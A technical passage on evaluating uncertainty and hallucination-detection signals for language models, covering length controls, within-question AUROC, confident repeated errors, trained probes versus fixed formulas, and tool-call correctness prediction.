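- Regression uses all the data at once. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) fits a straight line from length to score and keeps the residuals, and it finds that even scores already normalised for length can need this. A straight line would suit RAUQ badly, because its length penalty levels off after about a dozen tokens.
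- A combined model measures the gain directly. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tests models that read chest X-rays, length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence, question type and one other feature raised it only to 0.858.

Each control also removes useful information when the link between length and errors is real. A score that falls to 0.5 under a control may still help someone who has no other score, but it adds nothing beyond the token count.

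Computing a score on the first 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens of the same trace can help show where its accuracy comes from. If the score rises or falls steadily across many traces, including correct ones, that suggests length affects it.

The builder can also replace the internal values with a constant, as suggested earlier for RAUQ's attention weights. For the deep-thinking ratio, giving every trace the same number of late-settling tokens makes the score depend only on length. If this score ranks answers as well as the real ratio does, the layer data adds nothing to the ranking. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, ran a similar check on the attention-chain method described in the section on attention, which multiplies the probabilities of selected reasoning tokens. Replacing all those probabilities with one constant generally improved calibration, so the method's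 calibration gains could come from the number of selected tokens alone.

Answer length can also influence scores that seem to measure something else. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH500 problems. The count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a regression removed the effect of length.

Some internal signals do add information beyond length and entropy. Braun and colleagues built a training-free score, U-Lens, from directions in the hidden state that correspond to words of doubt, minus those for words of certainty. They read it two thirds of the way through the layers, at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and multiply it by mean token entropy. Within length bins, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.69, against 0.66 for entropy alone, so the hidden state added about 0.03. U-Lens has not yet been tested by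 comparing answers to the same question.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard one ten times and gets one right. A signal gives 0.8 to every answer to the easy question and 0.2 to every answer to the hard one. There are 100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in 81 pairs, the lower score in one, and the same score in 18, which each count as half. The signal's AUROC is therefore 0.90, even though right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

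*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) therefore also reports a within-question AUROC, which uses only pairs of answers to the same question. The signal in the example would get 0.5. For HARP, a trained probe, this restriction lowered the AUROC on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B from 0.775 to 0.678.

A signal that only recognises hard questions is enough for deciding when to send an answer to a reviewer, though the prompt-only baseline may do that just as well. Only the within-question figure matters for choosing among samples. If the builder tunes any settings, all the answers to a question must go in either the tuning data or the test data. Otherwise the test results can look better than they should, because the settings were tuned on some of the same questions.

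### New tasks, new models and honest intervals

A test on new tasks should keep the layer, direction and threshold chosen on the original task. Choosing the best layer again for each task hides a problem users will face, which is that a layer that works well on one task may work less well on another. Among the hidden-state measures that Yeats and colleagues tested, layers 30 and 31 worked best on multiplication, while layers 14 to 16 worked best on history and counting. One measure detected incoherent answers almost perfectly, so a test set with many incoherent answers could make it seem good at detecting false ones.

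A signal's weight in a combined formula can change sign even when the model's parameters stay the same. Althoubi combined six signals in a linear formula, and the probability of the answer tokens had a positive weight for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and a negative weight with reasoning on. Each weight also depends on the other five signals, so this does not prove that the probability alone would rank wrong answers above correct ones. Calibration transferred between models less well than ranking did. A formula fitted on Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo 3, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo 3.

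A confidence interval for the AUROC should come from resampling questions rather than individual answers. Sixteen traces for one problem are correlated, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. The builder draws questions at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. To compare two scores, the builder computes the difference between their AUROCs on each resample.

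The number of correct answers can limit precision as much as the number of questions. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested four detectors on 200 trivia questions with two 3-billion-parameter models, which answered only 12 and 5 questions correctly. A word-overlap baseline ranked first for Llama and semantic entropy for Qwen, but the intervals were too wide (0.13 to 0.36) to distinguish either from the runners-up.

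### When the uncertainty has another source

All these tests assume that a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) examines two other sources of uncertainty. It uses 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several valid answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. It tests 16 UQ methods on five models and measures PRR up to 75% rejection. The table gives averages over the models. The last column mixes the vague questions with the single-answer ones, and a response to a vague question counts as wrong unless it asks for clarification.

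| Score | One correct answer | Several valid answers | Vague questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |

Semantic Density has a clear lead only on questions with one correct answer. Stated confidence ranks second on those questions and last when several answers are valid, though this varied greatly between models.

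The two sources have opposite effects on uncertainty scores. If a model is asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War and knows both, it might give each a probability of 0.5. Sequence probability is then 0.5 and semantic entropy is 0.69, as if the model were guessing, although either answer is right. When a question was vague, the models almost never asked what the user meant. They picked one reading and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

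The study did not test signals from hidden states or attention. RAUQ starts from token probabilities, so it would probably have the first problem too. Whether layer-logit divergence also has it is unknown, but a builder could check with a few dozen questions that have several valid answers. Missing knowledge calls for retrieval or abstention and a vague question calls for clarification, while a choice among valid answers needs no intervention. A pipeline cannot choose among these responses from a single score.

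### Confident, repeated errors

Some errors come with no sign of uncertainty. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the wrong answer. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors where the answer varied between samples. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1 8B on SciQ.

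| Score | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Trained probe on hidden states | 0.925 | 0.792 |

Semantic entropy measures variation between sampled answers, so it misses errors that the model repeats. It falls below chance because some correct answers vary. The other scores probably weaken because the model produces a well-learned falsehood through much the same computation as a fact, and every signal from inside the model depends on that computation. The probe still reached 0.79, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors. But that probe was trained on labelled answers, and Tan and colleagues didn't test any training-free score that uses intermediate layers.

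An average over all questions hides the weakness. For a fixed set of correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the figures for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. If a fifth of the errors are repeated ones, semantic entropy scores

$$0.2 \times 0.461 + 0.8 \times 0.882 = 0.80,$$

which looks good. If they make up three fifths, it scores 0.63.

Repeated errors may well make up a growing share of all errors. On SciQ, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, on five benchmarks each. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, although the models also made fewer errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) adds that as models learn to say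 when they do not know, most of their remaining errors are confident ones.

Models can also be confidently wrong about facts they have learned. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of wrong answers to questions the model demonstrably could answer came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

A builder can report this group separately by resampling the test questions the model got wrong, which adds no computation in production. A second model is more promising for catching these errors than a second signal from the same model. Llama-3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Adding a probe on another model's hidden states raised the value in the table from 0.792 to 0.866.

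### A signal that fails the controls

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the results might look for a score defined as the lowest windowed agreement between layer 24 and the final layer. The hypothetical test set has 500 mathematics problems with eight answers each, and the brackets give 95% intervals from resampling problems.

| AUROC | Layer agreement | Shorter answers first | Mean token entropy |
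|---|---|---|---|
| All answers together | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) | 0.73 (0.70–0.76) | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) |
| Within ten length bins | 0.55 (0.52–0.58) | 0.52 (0.49–0.55) | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) |
| Same problem | 0.61 (0.57–0.65) | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) |
| Same problem, length removed | 0.51 (0.47–0.55) | 0.50 | 0.59 (0.55–0.63) |
| Science questions, same settings | 0.47 (0.43–0.51) | 0.58 (0.54–0.62) | 0.64 (0.60–0.68) |
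| Repeated errors only | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 0.54 (0.48–0.60) | 0.56 (0.50–0.62) |

Layer agreement looks like the best of the three scores in the first row alone, but most of its advantage over chance disappears within length bins. The remaining 0.55 seems to reflect problem difficulty, because it falls to 0.51 among answers to the same problem once length is removed. On science questions, the score may even be inversely related to correctness. Mean token entropy is lower in the first row but keeps some of its accuracy under every control, although it too is weak on repeated errors. These results support keeping entropy and the token count in the serving system and leaving out the logit lens.

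## What is lost by not training a detector

The tests in the previous section require hundreds or thousands of graded answers. Anyone who has these answers could also train a detector on the same internal signals. The detector usually ranks answers from its training task better than a fixed formula does, but it can do worse than perplexity, which needs no labels, on a new task.

### Probes at four points in the computation

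Liang and colleagues trained probes at each of their four observation points to predict whether an answer is correct. They used Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 3,000 questions each from TriviaQA, MMLU and PopQA, a set of questions about named entities. For every question, each model wrote one answer to be judged and 20 further samples.

The first probe uses eight features of the samples' meanings, such as semantic entropy and the number of distinct meanings. The second adds ten features of the token distributions. The third adds a compressed version of the last answer token's hidden state after layer 17, and the fourth adds attention statistics and the size of each layer's update. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models.

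| Features | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, PopQA | Qwen, MMLU | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.768 |
| + token distributions | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.773 |
| + hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.774 |
| + component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.775 |

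For Qwen on TriviaQA, the AUROC rises from 0.871 to 0.910, so the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers ranked in the wrong order falls from 12.9% to 9.0%. This is the largest AUROC gain among the nine combinations of model and dataset, and the average is 0.018.

The internal signals therefore contain information about correctness that a small classifier can use, but they add little here because the 20 samples already provide most of that information. Each probe keeps all the features of the one before, so the probe that reached 0.910 also has the eight numbers computed from the samples. The experiment measures what internal signals add to sampling, but not how well a probe would do without the samples, which a builder who wants to avoid sampling would need to know.

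Liang and colleagues also tested one established formula at each point: semantic entropy, mean token entropy, a minimal version of RAUQ, and INSIDE, which compares the hidden states of several sampled answers. They measured AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a score can flag most of the wrong answers without flagging many correct ones. No formula scored higher than the probe for the same point. Semantic entropy came close to its probe, and the minimal RAUQ fell furthest below its own.

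That gap probably overstates what training could add to RAUQ. The probe's inputs include hidden states and 20 samples, while RAUQ uses a single pass. Liang and colleagues also describe only how their minimal version selects heads, so it is unclear whether it uses token probabilities, the source of most of RAUQ's accuracy.

The hidden state helped most with errors that the model made confidently. Tan and colleagues similarly found that a probe on hidden states did much better than semantic entropy on repeated errors. Training a detector may therefore help more than the average gain if confident errors are the main concern.

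The output matrix is probably not the main reason logit-lens formulas fall short, even though it barely uses some directions of the hidden state. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, these directions account for 22% of the hidden state's squared length. A probe that used only these directions predicted correctness well, but adding them to a probe on the other directions hardly improved its predictions. The information therefore seems to be available in both sets of directions.

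### Ahead on the training task, behind on a new one

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with seven trained detectors on ten of their datasets, using Llama-3.1 8B. In the first test, they trained and tested each detector on the same dataset. In the second, they trained it on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one left out. The table gives mean PRRs. The perplexity figure is an average of their main results over the same ten datasets.

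| Method | Trained on the test task | Trained on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TAD | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| Sheeps | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| SATRMD+MSP | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| MIND | 0.441 | 0.179 |
| SAPLMA | 0.316 | 0.027 |
| Factoscope | 0.194 | 0.026 |
| RAUQ (no training) | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Perplexity (no training) | 0.385 | 0.385 |

TAD and Lookback Lens learn from attention weights. Lookback Lens, for example, fits a linear classifier to the share of each head's attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the answer so far. Sheeps, MIND and SAPLMA learn from hidden states.

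On the training task, five of the seven detectors beat RAUQ. Sheeps is 0.079 ahead of it, although Vazhentsev and colleagues write that RAUQ trails only the attention-based detectors. The best detector's lead over RAUQ (0.106) is more than twice RAUQ's lead over perplexity (0.047). Training helped most on GSM8K, where Sheeps had a PRR of 0.604 and RAUQ 0.323. It didn't help on CNN/DailyMail, where RAUQ was slightly ahead of the best detector, although the paper reports widely different figures for RAUQ on that dataset.

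On a new task, all seven detectors have a lower average than perplexity. The second column is therefore stronger evidence against moving a trained detector to a new task than for RAUQ in particular. However, Sheeps beat RAUQ on TruthfulQA, and SATRMD+MSP beat it on MMLU and CNN/DailyMail. SATRMD+MSP includes sequence probability (the MSP in its name), which may partly explain why it had the best average of the seven on new tasks.

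Training on nine datasets did not prevent the collapse and may have contributed to it. The datasets cover translation, summaries, trivia and arithmetic, which are graded in different ways and have different average scores. A detector can therefore lower its training error by learning to tell a translation from a summary, but this doesn't help it rank the answers within a new dataset.

Moving a detector from translation to arithmetic is a severe test. A support system that starts to receive questions about a new product faces a much smaller change. Detectors did better in other studies that tested smaller changes.

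### Learning from attention and from layers

AUROC comparisons don't show one advantage of training, which is that a classifier learns from the labels whether a high signal value means a correct answer. A fixed formula requires knowing this in advance, and published work disagrees about it for several signals. Decision trees can also learn that very high and very low values both suggest a wrong answer.

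**Attention divergence.** van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head's attention is from uniform. For a token that can attend to $T$ positions, the KL divergence from uniform is

$$D = \log T - H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the attention weights. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give $1.39 - 0.94 = 0.45$, and four equal weights give zero. Averaging over the answer's tokens leaves one number per head, or 1,024 for Mistral-7B. A logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero, combines them into a probability.

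The datasets had 1,319 to 2,000 labelled answers each, except for TruthfulQA, which had 272. Across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, AUROCs were about 0.84 on TriviaQA, 0.90 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 to 0.95 on GSM8K. The small TruthfulQA set was enough to rank answers well but not to give well-calibrated probabilities. Its ECE was over 0.20, compared with about 0.06 on TriviaQA. A linear classifier with more features than labelled answers can usually fit its training labels perfectly, so what it learns depends heavily on the regularization penalty.

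On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.78 and perplexity had 0.55. However, van Dijk took the perplexity figure from another paper, so the two figures may not be based on the same answers and grades. Answer length, a simple control, had an AUROC of 0.36 on TriviaQA, so preferring shorter answers would have given 0.64. A version of the probe that used only the prompt reached 0.77, so part of the signal comes from the question.

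Transfer between datasets was not tested. Good transfer looks unlikely because the probe did not select any single head on all four datasets.

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply the logit lens to three vectors in each layer: what the attention heads add, what the feed-forward network adds, and the hidden state itself. They record only the entropy of each resulting distribution, which gives 84 numbers for a 28-layer model. They then train a small neural network on these numbers.

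The neural network detector used 10,000 labelled examples per benchmark, four fifths of them for training. Its AUROC averaged 0.91 over three models and four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.63 for perplexity and 0.68 for length-normalised entropy. A linear classifier on the same inputs reached 0.88, so most of the advantage does not depend on the neural network.

Yang and colleagues also trained the same network on layer-logit divergences, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across the four benchmarks, and was lower on each than when the network was trained on entropies. Adding the divergences to the entropies changed the average AUROC by less than 0.001. The entropies are therefore the better choice for training a probe, and they don't require comparing layers.

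Transfer was much better than in the RAUQ comparison. A detector trained on one benchmark and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.848. The average was 0.678 for SAPLMA, the hidden-state detector whose performance had collapsed in the RAUQ comparison. All four benchmarks involve answering questions, so moving from one to another is a smaller change.

The answers may also have made the task easier. The model reads each answer in a single pass, and for two of the benchmarks the labels come with the data rather than from grading the model's output. Wrong answers from outside the model may share traits that its own mistakes lack. Before anyone relies on the result in a live system, it needs to be repeated on answers the model generated itself.

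In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) apply softmax directly to the entries of each layer's hidden state, as if each entry were a category, without using the output matrix. They then compute the KL divergence for every ordered pair of layers, which gives a map of 1,024 numbers for a 32-layer model. Boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, predict correctness from this map.

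The method needs a labelled set for each task. The main comparison is with a linear probe on the full hidden state rather than with token probabilities, so it doesn't show how much the method improves on perplexity. Compared with the probe, compressing the hidden state into a map lowered AUPRC by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points on the training task across the three models. It raised AUPRC by 1.0 to 2.9 points on other tasks, though a linear probe is easy to beat on a new task.

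The reported calibration gains are harder to interpret. Badash and colleagues define their Brier score as one minus the usual loss, so higher is better. On this scale, giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.75. For a 4-bit version of Qwen3-14B, they report average scores of 0.37 for the maps and 0.32 for the linear probe. Either both detectors' probabilities were far worse than a constant guess of 0.5, or the table uses a different scale from the one described. AUPRC remained high in that test, at 0.82 for the maps and 0.80 for the linear probe.

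*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) adds up the feed-forward updates layer by layer and describes the resulting path with eleven geometric features. A sparse linear probe, fitted to labelled outputs, combines these features. They do not change if all the vectors are scaled up or down, which avoids one of the problems with CoE-C.

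The baseline is the highest token probability on structured output. The comparison uses the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among accepted answers as the system accepts more of them. The probe improved AURC by up to 21 points, with larger gains where the baseline was more poorly calibrated, so an average user should expect a smaller gain. The probe's coefficients can also show which layer behaviors are associated with errors, such as committing early or reversing the direction of the path so far.

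**Tool calls.** An agent's mistaken tool call can do more damage than a wrong answer, for example by deleting a file. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a tool call is correct before the agent executes it. It uses the logit lens to read a complete draft of the call from every layer, taking the most probable token at each position. A separate language model measures how similar each draft is to the final call. A logistic regression or a random forest then makes the prediction from these similarities and the call's probability.

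They trained on 1,500 labelled calls to 50 tools and used another 750 to choose settings. Their score gives one point for executing a correct call, zero for not executing, and a penalty for executing a wrong one. With a penalty of 9 points, a call is worth executing only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct, since the expected score at 90% is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$. The table shows the average points per call over penalties that correspond to thresholds from near 0 to near 1.

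| Score | Llama3 8B | Llama3.1 8B | Llama3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| MICE, random forest, unseen tools | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.049 |

For Llama3 8B, using the raw token probability to decide when to call a tool scored about zero on average, no better than never calling one. Recalibrating the probability with the same labels raised the score to 0.118, and adding signals from the layers raised it by another 0.026. Recalibration also lowered a smoothed version of the ECE from 0.184 to 0.039, and the random forest did no better, at 0.040. Most of the apparent gain from internal signals therefore came from having labels.

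On unseen tools, the random forest did worse than recalibrated token probability for two of the three models. The comparison somewhat favors the recalibration, which had labels for all 50 tools. Still, Subramani and colleagues show that a trained detector should have to beat a score that takes little compute and has been recalibrated on the same labels as the detector.

### When to train

The cut-offs below are rough because none of these studies varied the number of labels, the task and the method together. The labels have to come from the task and model in question, and some must be held out for testing.

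| Labelled answers | The task will stay much the same | The task will keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | Fixed formula, using the labels to check its direction and calibrate it | Fixed formula, checked again after each change |
| 200 to 1,500 | Logistic regression on a few cheap scores | Fixed formula, recalibrated after each change |
| Over 1,500 | Trained probe, if it beats the regression on new questions | Regression on cheap scores, tested on each new task |

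In the middle row, the scores that take little compute would be sequence probability, mean token entropy, answer length and perhaps RAUQ. With a few hundred answers, four weights are much easier to estimate than a thousand. The regression is also the baseline for the bottom row, and a probe that beats it by less than the width of the confidence interval is not worth maintaining.

The cost of errors determines whether it pays to move down the table. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and staff can review 200. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, staff would find about 123 of the errors using a score with an AUROC of 0.871 and about 137 using one with 0.910. At $40 per missed error, the better score saves about $550 per 1,000 answers. If training it takes 2,000 extra labels at $2 each, the savings cover the labeling cost after about 7,000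 answers. A new model version may require new labels, in which case a system that changes models every 5,000 answers would lose money.

High stakes are not a reason to train a detector if the task keeps changing. TAD's PRR fell by more than half on new tasks, and an operator can't tell from a detector's output that this has happened. The builder can instead run perplexity alongside the probe and send an answer to review if either score is poor. This means more reviews but limits the damage when the probe fails.

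The need for explanation matters mainly in the bottom row. If an operator has to justify each score to a customer or an auditor, a fixed formula or a regression on four named scores is the safer choice, because anyone can recompute it and see which input lowered the confidence. A sparse probe with a thousand candidate heads explains less than its short list of weights suggests. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest weights and refitted the probe, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.858 to 0.872. Other heads evidently carried the same information, so an auditor could not have used the original list to locate the model's uncertainty.
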